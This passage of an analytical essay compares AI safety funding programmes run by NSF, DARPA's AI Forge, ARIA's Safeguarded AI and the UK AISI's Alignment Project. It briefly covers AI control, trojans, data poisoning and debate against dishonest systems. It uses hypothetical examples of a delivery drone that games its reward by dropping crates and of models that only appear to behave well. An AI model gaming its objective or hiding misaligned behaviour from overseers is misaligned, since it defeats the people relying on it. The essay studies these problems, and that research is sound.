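NSF ran the peer review and chose the projects. The philanthropies could watch the process, read the proposals and unsigned reviews, and later see the researchers' reports. Their employees couldn't take part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support. An outside funder could use a partnership like this to steer public money. If the philanthropies influenced the programme, they probably did so earlier, while the partners were deciding what it would cover.

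NSF also told researchers to credit both philanthropies in their papers. An acknowledgement of this programme is better evidence than most because, before the work began, the funders had published a description of the research they wanted.

Unusually, the call excluded projects that would make systems safer mainly as a side effect of improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks. For example, NSF would have rejected a proposal to halve the error rate of a pedestrian detector, even though fewer errors should mean fewer accidents. It could have considered a project to train the same detector to recognize when fog had made its camera unreliable, so that the car could slow down.

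The rule makes sense because companies already have commercial reasons to improve accuracy. It also makes it harder to get funding by relabeling existing work as safety research. But many methods improve safety and performance together. Training language models on human preferences made them both more useful and less likely to give harmful answers, and reviewers might have disagreed about which was the side effect.

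NSF also excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, perhaps because it has other programmes for cybersecurity. TrojAI's search for sabotaged models would probably not have qualified.

Every proposal needed four labelled sections, and NSF returned it without review if one was missing:

1. Components: which parts of the system learn, and why they suit the task.
2. Rationale: what "safe" means for the whole system, in plain language but precisely, and why it matters.
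3. Safety plan: the conditions under which the system should be safe, and a technique for establishing how far it is.
4. Validation: how the team would test that technique, through simulation, prototypes and work with actual systems.

Suppose a team building a drone to deliver medical supplies promises that at least 99% of crates will arrive intact in winds of up to 40 kilometres an hour. If the true rate were only 99% and flights were independent, the chance of n intact deliveries in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. The team would therefore need about 300 flights without a broken crate to be reasonably confident of its promise. It could run many of these flights in a simulator, but NSF also required Synergy projects to experiment on an actual learning system.

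NSF did not require mathematical proof that a system was safe for all possible inputs, which it accepted "may be difficult, if not impossible". It said that researchers would often have to rely on test conditions that were realistic but suitably pessimistic. For the drone, this might mean testing in stronger gusts than researchers would expect from the weather records. But someone still has to think of the conditions, so the drone could pass every test and fail in a kind of weather that nobody had included.

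### The first awards

The first 11 awards came to $10.9 million, or just under $1 million each. NSF had planned for nine in the first year.

Several projects continued the work on safe autonomy that DARPA and NASA had funded for years. Princeton proposed software that would watch a self-driving car or home robot through a camera and intervene when necessary. The University of Illinois and the University of South Carolina planned "Data-enabled Simplex", a new version of an established form of run-time assurance, meant to cope with unexpected changes and unknown obstacles. The University of Virginia planned to search for rare but realistic situations that make self-driving software fail, then improve the software to prevent those failures from recurring. Engineers ran a similar search in a simulator on Boeing's taxiing system.

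NSF did not need autonomous aircraft and let applicants choose which systems to study, yet it received proposals for many of the same kinds of project as DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. This suggests that researchers, many of whom already worked on robots and control systems, contributed a good deal to the popularity of safe autonomy, as did the military's interest in vehicles.

Two awards were closer to current concerns about general-purpose AI. A Harvard project was to develop checks and fail-safes for generative systems such as ChatGPT, with mathematical assurance that the systems would not stray from their intended behaviour. The University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Illinois planned algorithms for assessing AI that produces its output step by step, as a language model does. Theirs is the only one of the 11 summaries NSF published that mentions aligning AI with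 human values.

No summary mentions rewards that fail to capture what people want, although NSF had listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures it wanted to prevent. The summaries are only a sentence or two long and could easily have left this out. The required sections may also have discouraged such projects, because they are easier to fill in with a clear safety specification, and research on reward misspecification usually starts from the worry that people can't write down everything they want.

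NSF has since archived the call. Applicants had to begin their titles with "SLES", so awards from either round are easier to find in the public record than most alignment research. AI Forge addresses some of the same problems, but DARPA leads it and its terms are very different, so it is at most a partial successor.

### From the AI Action Plan to AI Forge

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which told DARPA to lead a programme on "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". Interpretability research tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. The plan named NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's centre for AI testing and standards, as partners. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the main guide for applicants, quotes the plan's instruction to DARPA.

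The three subjects thus came from the White House, whereas a DARPA programme usually starts with a manager's own idea. The DARPA manager, Matthew Marge, still had to turn these into research problems. In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA reports that the participants agreed on the challenges. It lists no universities among them, although universities will do the research.

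Inviting the companies had clear advantages, because they know how the newest systems fail and have models and computing power that few professors could afford. But a company might favour problems it wants someone else to pay to solve. DARPA tells companies on its programme page that taking part will build their credibility in national security and let them draw on the country's best university researchers.

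DARPA justifies the programme by arguing that industry underfunds these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. This is only partly convincing, because leading AI companies do their own research on interpretability and control. The argument is stronger for needs that few commercial customers have, such as an AI agent that can work with files at several levels of secrecy without leaking information between levels.

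On 1 June 2026, DARPA published 15 challenges, five under each heading, which it announced in *AI Forge* (2026). The same day, it asked universities to describe their staff, facilities and interests by 22 June, and nearly 130 replied. The replies show that many universities were willing to consider this work on DARPA's terms, which included sharing their results. They are weak evidence of the "urgent, nationwide demand" for the programme that DARPA says they validate, because a reply could be at most eight pages long and did not commit the university to anything, according to the request, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026).

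### The 15 challenges

Under interpretability, DARPA asks for explanations that help people predict a model's behaviour and trace its failures. It wants researchers to identify the internal mechanisms that cause a decision, since many current methods show only which features correlate with it. Another challenge is to explain failures that occur after a long series of interactions and may be caused by a small event much earlier. DARPA also wants software to produce explanations automatically, but warns that this could lead to "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and too much trust. Its earlier Explainable AI programme ran into the same difficulty.

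DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". Many alignment researchers use the term more narrowly, for measures that should work even if a model is trying to get around them. DARPA's aims cover both meanings. It wants people to be able to specify goals, prevent unintended behaviour, correct a system quickly, and keep overseeing AI as it becomes more capable. The five challenges call for:

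- models that recognize when they should defer to a person;
- reliable records of where each part of a system came from and what has changed;
- agents that stay within the limits people have set;
- quick correction when an agent departs from its instructions;
- tests that predict how an agent will behave in real use.

The overview of these challenges also mentions keeping "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". A defence agency's list of research problems therefore now includes the risk of losing control of advanced AI, which once concerned mainly a few researchers and charities.

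DARPA's mission is most obvious under adversarial robustness, the subject that NSF had excluded in 2023. DARPA describes opponents that probe a system thousands of times a second, corrupt its training data or take over some of the agents in a team. Like IARPA in the TrojAI programme, it is concerned about trojans. It thinks the integrity of data gathered from the whole internet probably cannot be guaranteed, so it asks for ways to limit the damage from corrupted data.

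One challenge under this heading concerns systems that keep learning while in use. DARPA holds that the operational benefits of such learning outweigh the risks, because periodic retraining may be too slow when an enemy changes tactics. Applicants can propose ways to make continual learning more secure. A hospital regulator might first ask whether a system should keep learning at all, but applicants would find it hard to fit that question about a weapon or an intelligence system into the challenge.

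DARPA promised to revise the challenges every six months. By October 2026 it had replaced the 15 with nine, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, a page by the company that runs the programme's website. They come under four headings:

| Heading | Challenges in the second cycle |
|---|---|
| AI interpretability | Predicting emerging failures; establishing what caused them |
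| AI control | Keeping agents within authorized bounds; checking that they remain steerable as objectives change; controlling AI that does research by itself |
| Adversarial robustness | Protecting a mission from opponents who adapt; keeping AI secure and available after an attack |
| AI assurance | Verifying scientific results that exceed human expertise; justifying continued trust in a system over time |

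AI that does research by itself is now a separate challenge under the heading "control". In June, DARPA mentioned it there mainly as an example of something that might need strict limits. Assurance now has its own heading too, though its problem of checking science beyond human expertise was previously listed under interpretability.

CAISI's name also changed between the two cycles, and GovSignals now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order of 29 September 2026 had introduced the term "super intelligence", and NSF says it is adding the term to its communications as directed.

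### Project Ventures

AI Forge calls its projects "Project Ventures". In June, DARPA expected each to cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more and last up to a year, and it expected to make several awards each year. It capped projects in the first cycle at $1.5 million, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. The cap covers salaries and overheads, while teams estimate their computing needs separately. A Synergy project in NSF's programme could also receive $1.5 million, but over four years, so AI Forge can pay a team four times as much per year.

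Riverside Research, a non-profit, handles the applications. Each university can submit one abstract per cycle, which must address a single challenge in no more than five pages. A Governing Council picks some teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day", then selects the winners, who have 12 months to do the work before they demonstrate their results to the council. The lead researcher must spend at least 20% of their time on the project and must be a US citizen or permanent resident.

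These rules favour teams that can start at once. Training a new doctoral student takes much longer than 12 months, and theoretical work fits this schedule even less well than it fits ANSR's. A university with several good ideas also has to choose one to submit before any outside expert sees the others. NSF's programme limited how many proposals each researcher could join, but not how many a university could submit.

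NSF's *AI Forge* refers readers to DARPA's page, and the selection process looks much more like DARPA's than NSF's. The listed government sponsors include the Army, Navy, Air Force, Cyber Command, and IARPA.

GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* reported that the first cycle had closed by late August 2026. At the time, the programme's website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. GovSignals later gave 23 October as the publication date for the next schedule. AI Forge therefore provides evidence mostly of DARPA's intentions, whereas NSF's programme also has a list of awards to compare with its call.

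### Two descriptions of reward misspecification

Suppose the drone carrying medical supplies earns a point for every crate it drops at the right address within an hour. It may learn to save time by dropping crates from high up instead of landing, which would earn a high score but destroy the medicine. Researchers could study this problem under either programme, but they would describe it differently to fit each programme's text.

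| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to be obeyed | Nobody in particular; applicants choose a safety property and justify it | The operator, although some definitions refer to "human intent" |
| What counts as failure | Competently achieving an unintended objective | A goal that does not capture what people intended, or a capability that fails in a new situation |
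| What evidence researchers need | Proof or experiments showing that the system meets a precise specification under stated conditions | Tests and indicators that the model keeps to the operator's intent, even when it changes |

NSF doesn't specify whose intentions an "unintended" objective violates. A team working on the drone could choose the intentions of the hospital, the patients or the people living under the drone's route, as long as it could express that choice as a precise statement about safety. NSF does hold developers responsible for making sure undesirable behaviour doesn't arise.

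DARPA says that goal misspecification occurs when a reward or training objective fails to capture "the true human intent", a definition most alignment researchers would accept. But as evidence, it asks for signs that the model follows "operator intent". The two are the same if the operator wrote the reward and nobody else is affected. They can differ on a real mission, where a software company may have written the reward, a commander may have set the objective, and the operator may have only just received the machine.

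DARPA pairs misspecification with goal misgeneralization, which it describes as a learned capability that works in training but fails catastrophically in a new situation. Alignment researchers usually use the term for cases where the capability survives but the machine uses it to pursue the wrong goal. Suppose that in training the medic always stood beside a white truck. If the drone then flies perfectly through its first snowstorm to an empty white truck while the medic waits elsewhere, it has learned the wrong goal, whereas crashing in the snow would be a loss of capability.

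The difference affects which remedies will work. More practice in snow may help the drone that crashes, but it could make the other drone better at reaching the wrong place. NSF's phrase about competently achieving unintended objectives describes the truck problem better than DARPA's definition does. Elsewhere, the AI Forge report mentions learned goals that diverge from the operator's intent, so DARPA's staff were aware of the problem even if this definition leaves it out.

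DARPA's proposed remedy is more ambitious than NSF's. It wants models that recognize the limits of their competence and stop to ask for guidance when the stakes are high. This is a change from Assured Autonomy, whose web page treated heavy operator involvement as a drawback. A simple rule shows what the model would have to work out. If p is the chance that it has misunderstood its goal, L is the harm if it has, and c is the cost of asking, it should ask when

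p × L > c

provided that the operator can put it right. Suppose the drone thinks there is a 2% chance that it has misunderstood, and a mistake would cost 100 units. The expected harm is 0.02 × 100 = 2. If asking costs 1 unit, it should ask. If the medic is under fire and the delay costs 5, it should carry on.

A mission can change what an AI system should do without changing the method. DARPA's report says that national security needs AI that can act faster than traditional human oversight allows, but it also calls for AI that stops to ask. These aims conflict most when a decision is both urgent and serious, which is common in combat.

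The rule also depends on the machine having a good estimate of p, and a misspecified reward can make the machine confident about the wrong thing. A drone may have an accurate estimate of its chance of hitting the address from 200 metres up, yet assign no uncertainty to whether people want it to hit the address. Teaching it the limits of its competence would not help, because it is already competent at the task. It would need to be uncertain about the goal itself, as the robot in *Inverse Reward Design* was about lava. DARPA's challenge also covers how models can defer when their goals change, which leaves room for such work, but a team could meet much of the challenge by studying uncertainty about facts.

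The evidence each agency asks for has a different weakness. NSF's applicants have to specify safety in advance, so they may prove that a system satisfies an incomplete specification. For instance, it might cover broken crates but omit noise over a village at night. DARPA's applicants have to show that a model follows an intention that may change during the mission. No fixed list of rules can capture this completely, and researchers could end up testing only the changes of mind that are easy to stage. The evidence would be stronger if it combined precise limits on the worst outcomes with trials in which real operators change their minds.

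### Obedience to an operator

Critics can object that defence calls reduce alignment to obeying an operator. A machine that perfectly follows its operator's intent will do so even when that intent is cruel or illegal. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, but none of AI Forge's 15 challenges addresses how a machine should respond to such an order. The challenges also don't address what it should do when two people with a legitimate claim on it want different things, or how much weight it should give to civilians who have no say in its instructions.

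If L in the rule for asking counts only harm to the mission, the drone will not stop to ask about a risk to people on the ground, however large it is. The mathematics works equally well if L includes their safety, but someone has to decide to include it. DARPA wrote in its conclusion that it wants AI whose performance is "aligned with our national security interests", which leaves the decision to the government.

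DARPA funds some research on wider military values through ASIMOV, but a method developed under AI Forge for making AI obey could be put into use without incorporating anything from ASIMOV.

The main reply is that the technical problem is the same whoever gives the instructions. Developers can't yet reliably make an AI system pursue the goal they choose, and until they can, they won't be able to make it follow the laws of war or respect civilians. A drone that breaks medicine to earn points fails the soldier, the patient and the charity that paid for the medicine. Abbeel and Ng's learner picked up the "nasty" driving style as readily as the "nice" one. This is a reason to worry about who uses such methods, but it also shows that the same research can serve very different aims.

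Some people in the alignment community seem to accept this reply. *Launching University RFI and Critical AI Challenges Report*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work, shared Marge's invitation to universities. It called the programme a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military systems. One practical reason to agree is that armed forces will probably use AI anyway, and if alignment research stays in universities and companies, the military may use systems that nobody can correct.

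The reply is convincing for most of the control challenges. A model that detects when it may have misunderstood, accepts correction and behaves the same in use as in testing would be safer for hospitals as well as armies. AI Forge also encourages teams to release results under permissive open-source licences, so civilian developers should be able to use them.

But the reply doesn't address whom a machine should obey or when it should refuse. Better obedience can make these questions more urgent, because a government that wants to do something terrible often needs many people's cooperation, and some of them may refuse. Machines that never refuse would remove that obstacle. People who mainly fear that AI will escape human control therefore have good reason to welcome AI Forge, while those who fear what a government could do with perfectly obedient machines have reason to want research on refusal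 funded as well. NSF's programme was open to such a project if the applicant could state precisely what the machine should refuse to do.

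## Calls for proposals in Britain and other countries

AI Forge serves American national security. Two British programmes fund overlapping research for mostly civilian reasons, and they give more attention to people who are affected by an AI system but never give it instructions. ARIA, a government research agency modelled on DARPA, runs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on mathematical proofs of safety. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, runs the Alignment Project, which gives grants to researchers in several countries.

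ARIA is hard to classify because it has no practical task of its own, such as defence, but its programme directors choose goals and can stop work much as DARPA's managers do. It looks for capabilities that could bring large social and economic benefits and that probably wouldn't appear without its money.

### The original design of Safeguarded AI

David Dalrymple, a software engineer usually known as davidad, was the programme's first director. ARIA published his plan in early 2024. He wanted to show that businesses could use very capable AI in risky settings without having to trust it. For example, an AI system that designed a controller for a power grid would also have to supply a proof that the controller was safe.

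The design had four main parts, most of which the agency still describes in ARIA's *Funded projects*:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system and its surroundings behave;
- a safety specification, which sets out what must not happen, or how likely it may be;
- a proof certificate, which is an argument that the controller meets the specification in the world model, in a form that a computer can check quickly;
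- a gatekeeper, which lets the controller run only if the certificate passes the check.

Suppose an AI system designs a controller for the pumps that empty a flood tank after a storm. The tank overflows if the water reaches level 10. In the world model, each minute the level rises by 1 with probability 1/3 or falls by 1 with probability 2/3, until the tank is empty. The specification allows at most a 1% chance of an overflow when the water starts at level 2.

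The AI system offers a certificate in the form of a danger score for each level x:

V(x) = 2^(x−10)

The gatekeeper checks that the score is never negative, that it is at least 1 when the tank overflows, and that on average it doesn't rise from one minute to the next. The last check works out as

1/3 × 2V(x) + 2/3 × ½V(x) = V(x).

A theorem in probability then guarantees that the chance of an overflow is at most the starting score of 2⁻⁸, or about 0.4%, so the controller passes. The exact chance is about 0.3%.

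Mathematicians call a score like this a supermartingale. ARIA is paying a team at the University of Birmingham to develop such certificates. Finding a suitable function for a real power grid may be extremely hard, but checking one is much easier, so the gatekeeper doesn't need to trust the AI system that found it.

However, the guarantee applies only to the world model. If the storm is so heavy that the water is as likely to rise as to fall, the real chance of an overflow from level 2 is 20%, and the certificate still passes every check. One remedy is to keep comparing the model with what happens and hand control to a backup when the two differ. This is again run-time assurance, in which engineers usually prove only that the backup is safe, but Safeguarded AI was also meant to provide proofs about the main controller.

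Dalrymple's plan also had a political aim. According to Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan that replaced it in May 2026, the programme was meant to build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. A successful demonstration would have shown governments that they could adopt such a rule without losing the economic benefits of AI.

### The change of direction

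ARIA originally divided the programme into proof tools, machine learning and applications. It set aside £18 million for machine learning, mainly to adapt AI models to use the proof tools. By November 2025, its competition for this money was close to its deadline.

In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed in a call. ARIA had not yet chosen a team, so it had no award to cancel. It moved the £18 million to the proof tools.

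Dalrymple's reason was that AI had improved faster than he expected. Every leading model of the previous year had surprised him, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, showed the same thing. He now thought AI companies would soon produce most of the abilities that ARIA had planned to pay for.

That was a good reason to stop, because a public agency gets little for its money if it trains a specialised model that a general one overtakes a few months later. The episode also shows how much freedom ARIA gives its directors. An NSF officer who lost faith in a competition would still have to deal with the proposals and the review panel. But ARIA's approach hurt the applicants, some of whom had presumably spent weeks on their bids.

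ARIA then reconsidered the applications. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems, such as energy grids and supply chains. The teams from the first round could finish their work. One had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and was building mathematical models of how drugs reach patients.

Faster progress was only one of ARIA's reasons for this. Another, according to Ammann, was that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. On the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA wrote that events had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

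This undermined the original plan more than the speed of progress did. A gatekeeper protects the public only if dangerous systems have to pass through it. If anyone can directly access a model that helps with cyberattacks, a safer way of using AI will attract careful users but do little to stop the others. ARIA therefore decided to focus on making society harder to attack.

The programme is now less directly about alignment. In 2024 it mainly aimed to limit what a powerful AI system could do, and in 2026 it mostly aims to protect what such a system, or a person using one, might damage. The tools could still support a gatekeeper if governments became interested again. Dalrymple has since become an adviser, and Ammann, who had helped him run the programme from the start, has taken over as director.

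### The thesis of May 2026

Ammann notes that AI agents can write software much faster than people can check it, so she wants a free set of tools that large numbers of agents could use to produce proofs. She divides the work into four problems.

The researchers first need a language for world models. Engineers describe a power station with differential equations, a computer network with discrete states and the weather with probabilities, and it is hard to prove anything about a system that combines all three. ARIA has paid more than a dozen teams to work on a common language, many of them specialists in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics about how structures fit together. Ammann compares the goal to the relational model of 1970, which became the basis of most modern databases. The teams include a few people without a university post. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher,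 led a project on the learning theory of AI safety.

The tools also need somewhere to store the proofs. Ammann describes a database that would accept a theorem only if it came with a proof that passed the database's checks. Thousands of agents could then build on each other's results without trusting each other, because the database would reject a false lemma before another agent could use it.

When a machine can check the proofs, people can spend their time on the specification, where mistakes become more important. Dalrymple argued in the interview that a proof checker gives an AI system feedback that is much harder to "reward hack" than ordinary tests, because a program has to be correct in every case. This is true only if the specification is right. If a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.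 Ammann therefore asks for tools that help people find odd cases and hidden assumptions in a specification before they rely on it.

Ammann also asks who should decide what a specification permits. In the flood tank example, somebody had to choose the 1% limit. People who live beside the tank would like a lower one, while those who pay for the pumps may prefer to save money. She suggests that the groups could deliberate together or use mathematical methods of bargaining. In one standard method, which the mathematician John Nash proposed, they choose the option with the largest product of everyone's gains, compared with having no agreement:

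| Permitted chance of overflow | Gain to residents | Gain to bill-payers | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 1% | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 3% | 2 | 7 | 14 |

The method favours the 1% limit because multiplying the gains favours the option in which both groups do fairly well. Adding the gains would not distinguish it from the 0.5% limit, since both total 10. The result still depends on who takes part and how their gains are measured.

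ARIA's civilian mission probably explains why its programme includes the question of who decides an AI system's specifications. Ammann wants specifications close to what "affected publics would endorse on reflection". AI Forge's challenges don't include this question, because DARPA assumes that the operator, or the government behind the operator, decides. ARIA has paid researchers to work on the question but has not resolved it.

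Ammann acknowledges that much could go wrong. She expects AI to help write the specifications too, where a proof checker gives less protection. She also lists as an open question whether the programme should assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030.

### Cybersecurity first

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for work on cybersecurity. ARIA argues in its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that attackers currently have an advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders have to protect every way in. AI adds to this advantage by making flaws easier to find. But ARIA attributes the advantage itself to the way people build software. If engineers can specify everything a program should do and prove that it does nothing else, an attacker has no flaw to find.

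The argument is sound within limits, most of which ARIA states itself. It does not cover attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems or tamper with a supplier's products. ARIA estimates that attacks on software alone cause 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of the losses. ARIA's estimate that a solution would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year deserves less weight because it is based on a rough projection of total losses.

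ARIA also had evidence that AI could do much of the work. In a 2025 benchmark with more than 12,000 specifications, ordinary language models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification. The success rate was 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. Models have improved a great deal since.

ARIA planned to fund three to six "blue teams" to build software, at about £2.5–3.5 million each, and a single "red team" to attack all of it. No organisation could do both jobs. The work runs in cycles of eight weeks:

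1. For six weeks, each blue team builds a component and proves that it has certain security properties.
2. For one week, the red team tries to break it. By then it has been able to watch the whole development.
3. In the last week, the blue team studies the results and agrees a new target with ARIA.

Kathleen Fisher, who led DARPA's HACMS programme, is now ARIA's chief executive, and ARIA's programme clearly resembles HACMS. HACMS had 18 months between attacks, but ARIA chose a much shorter cycle because it can't predict what AI will be able to prove a year from now. For the same reason, it lets teams raise their targets as they go.

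The budget also reflects how much ARIA expects AI to do. ARIA assumes that a blue team will have only two to four people and spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. About eight cycles fit between the planned start in September 2026 and the end in November 2027. Computing could therefore cost up to £1.6 million, or around half of a typical award.

A week is a short time to attack a complicated system, even with AI and a full view of the design, so a component's survival is only modest evidence that it would withstand a hostile state with a year to attack it. Most of the assurance has to come from the proofs, and the red team is useful mainly for finding what the specifications left out. In September 2026 ARIA was still accepting applications from blue teams.

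### The Alignment Project

Safeguarded AI funds one approach to safety in depth, while the AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted more people to try more approaches. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million and a share of £5 million in cloud computing from Amazon Web Services, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

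AISI's *Our priority research areas* defines the programme's scope with two questions: how to prevent AI systems from doing things that endanger "our collective security" even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try in the first place. In both, AISI treats AI systems working against people as a realistic possibility. This is the problem alignment researchers worry about most, and AISI's call is the most explicit about it of those compared here.

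AISI grouped its more detailed questions by academic subject so that people outside the field could find something they knew how to work on. My Research Connect's listing for researchers, *AISI Alignment Project*, shows that the subjects included information theory, cryptography, cognitive science, interpretability and benchmark design.

Complexity theory, for instance, is the study of how hard it is to solve problems and check the solutions. If an AI system writes a thousand-page argument that a reactor design is safe, and nobody has time to read it, a second system could look for the weakest step and claim that it is wrong. The first would defend that step, and the two would keep narrowing the dispute until a person could settle it by checking a single line. Complexity theorists have long studied how a judge with little time can get reliable answers from powerful experts who disagree. AISI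 wants to know when this approach also works with AI systems, and when a dishonest system could hide its error.

AISI wrote on LessWrong that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. This is unusually good evidence that these areas were neglected, because a funder identified the gaps before it asked for proposals, but it is still only AISI's opinion. AISI also warned that some areas, including debate between AI systems, had longer descriptions only because its own teams had worked on them.

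AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60 projects, so about one application in 13 succeeded. The number of applications somewhat overstates demand, because the first stage required little more than a thousand words. A shortage of money was probably not the only reason most applications failed, since AISI also required each one to pass five tests: relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the ability of the team.

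Shortlisted applicants then worked for several weeks with a "research sponsor" from AISI, who helped them improve the plan and the budget. This gives AISI more influence over the research than NSF usually has, though much less than DARPA. AISI recommended that projects last between six months and two years, and it pays them monthly in arrears if they meet their milestones. Two years gives theoretical work more time than AI Forge's 12 months, but it's still short for a mathematician who is new to the subject.

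By February 2026 more partners had joined, and the total had reached £27 million. If all of it went to the 60 projects, they received an average of £450,000 each, but it is not entirely clear that it did. AISI described the £27 million as the funding available when it announced the awards, but later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it had awarded over £27 million in the first round.

The UK government funded the research partly for security and partly for economic growth. In its *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption". A funder seeking growth might favour research that reassures people. That would be a mistake, because DARPA's Explainable AI programme showed that people can come to trust a system more without using it any better. But the economic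 mission appears mainly in the press releases. The research questions are about dangerous behaviour, so a project that found a new reason to distrust AI would fit them well.

AISI and the government both promised a second round in the summer of 2026, but it doesn't seem to have taken place. AISI later closed applications and wrote that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026 that the government planned to give the institute another £120 million. The report did not mention how much would go to outside researchers, and testing models is a large part of the institute's work.

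### Three funded projects

AISI chose three projects to illustrate the range of its awards. The first is from LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building Scientist AI, a system meant to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, in the hope that it will have no hidden aims. The system also tracks where its information came from, so that it can separate facts from opinions.

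The design would be attractive if it worked. Its main weakness is that the explanations may not be faithful, so LawZero would have to show that the conversation determines the conclusion.

Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are using the economics of incentives and information to study subjects that include AI memory. Suppose a company wants to know whether a confidential report is worth buying. A human consultant can't promise to forget what she reads, so the seller may refuse to show her the report. An AI agent could read it, give a verdict and then have its memory erased. Erasing memory might also help people control AI, since a system that can't remember earlier conversations would be less able to carry out a long plan. But it could also make the system less useful, and the economists want to understand such trade-offs.

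At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying the algorithms that train AI models. Training is a little like letting a ball roll through a landscape in which lower ground means fewer errors. With ordinary methods, the ball loses energy and comes to rest in a valley, but nobody can easily predict which one. Silverstein and a colleague developed a method in which the ball never loses energy, so it keeps moving, and researchers can predict what share of its time it will spend in each valley. If one valley contains models that behave well and another contains models that only appear to, the method might help researchers steer training towards the right one. They first have to test it at a useful scale and find out whether good and bad models lie in different valleys.

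None of these projects would be an obvious candidate for Assured Autonomy or ANSR, because they involve no vehicle, mission or demonstration in front of soldiers. Their presence suggests that a government's choice of mission affects who applies. Economists and physicists applied when a government asked directly about misaligned AI without tying the question to a machine it wanted to use.

### Money from AI companies

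The Alignment Project's backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, all of which sell AI or the computing power it runs on. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

Critics can object that companies shouldn't help pay for public research into the dangers of their own products. A company would rather see research that makes its models more reliable than research showing that it should withdraw them. Even if it doesn't interfere, researchers who hope for another grant may avoid subjects that could embarrass a backer. AISI's position is particularly delicate because it also tests these companies' models before release. The ties are also growing, as EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would together provide a new national biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in resources.

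OpenAI says its money did not influence which projects AISI chose. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the grant as a way to fund more projects that had already passed review. The dates support this, since AISI published its research questions in July 2025 and received the full proposals in October, but did not announce OpenAI as a partner until February 2026. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have shaped the questions. It might have influenced the final choice among the shortlisted projects, but there is no sign that it did. The dates are not evidence against influence by Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which had been partners since the launch.

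AISI told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. A panel that excluded the research sponsors assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the decisions. Researchers own what they produce, but the project receives a free licence to use it and can pass that licence on.

Other rules leave funders more room for influence. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed each funder to score proposals by its own criteria. Limits on publication could also depend on the funder, and AISI advised researchers to ask theirs about any requirements before releasing results. These rules may exist mainly for start-ups, which could receive venture capital instead of a grant and might have trade secrets to protect, but a university researcher funded by an AI company could have faced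 them too. NSF was stricter with Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, where it alone chose the projects.

The advisory board raises a similar problem. AISI's list of expert advisers includes Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, and Bengio, whose own non-profit won a grant. The advisory board guides the direction of the research, and nothing suggests that either man took part in a decision that affected his organisation. Few leading alignment experts lack ties to a company or a potential applicant. Still, the public would have better grounds for confidence if AISI published which funder paid for each project, what extra criteria that funder used and which advisers had recused themselves.

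On balance, taking the money seems reasonable. Companies create much of the risk, so it is fair that they pay for some of the research on it, and without OpenAI's share AISI might have had to drop a dozen average-sized projects. The subjects are also reassuring, because a company seeking cheap product development would be unlikely to start with complexity theory. The risk of companies steering the programme toward their products is greater in any later round, because they would already be partners when AISI wrote the questions. Some journalists raised other concerns. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) referred in its headline to questions about "digital sovereignty", and Tom Quinn, writing for Digit, asked whether spending on safety could keep pace with the industry.

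### AISI's smaller grants

AISI had already run two smaller programmes. For one, the Systemic Safety Grants, it worked with Britain's research councils, which used more than 150 outside reviewers to screen over 300 applications. AISI then chose 20 projects, gave each up to £200,000, and announced them in *Strengthening AI Resilience*.

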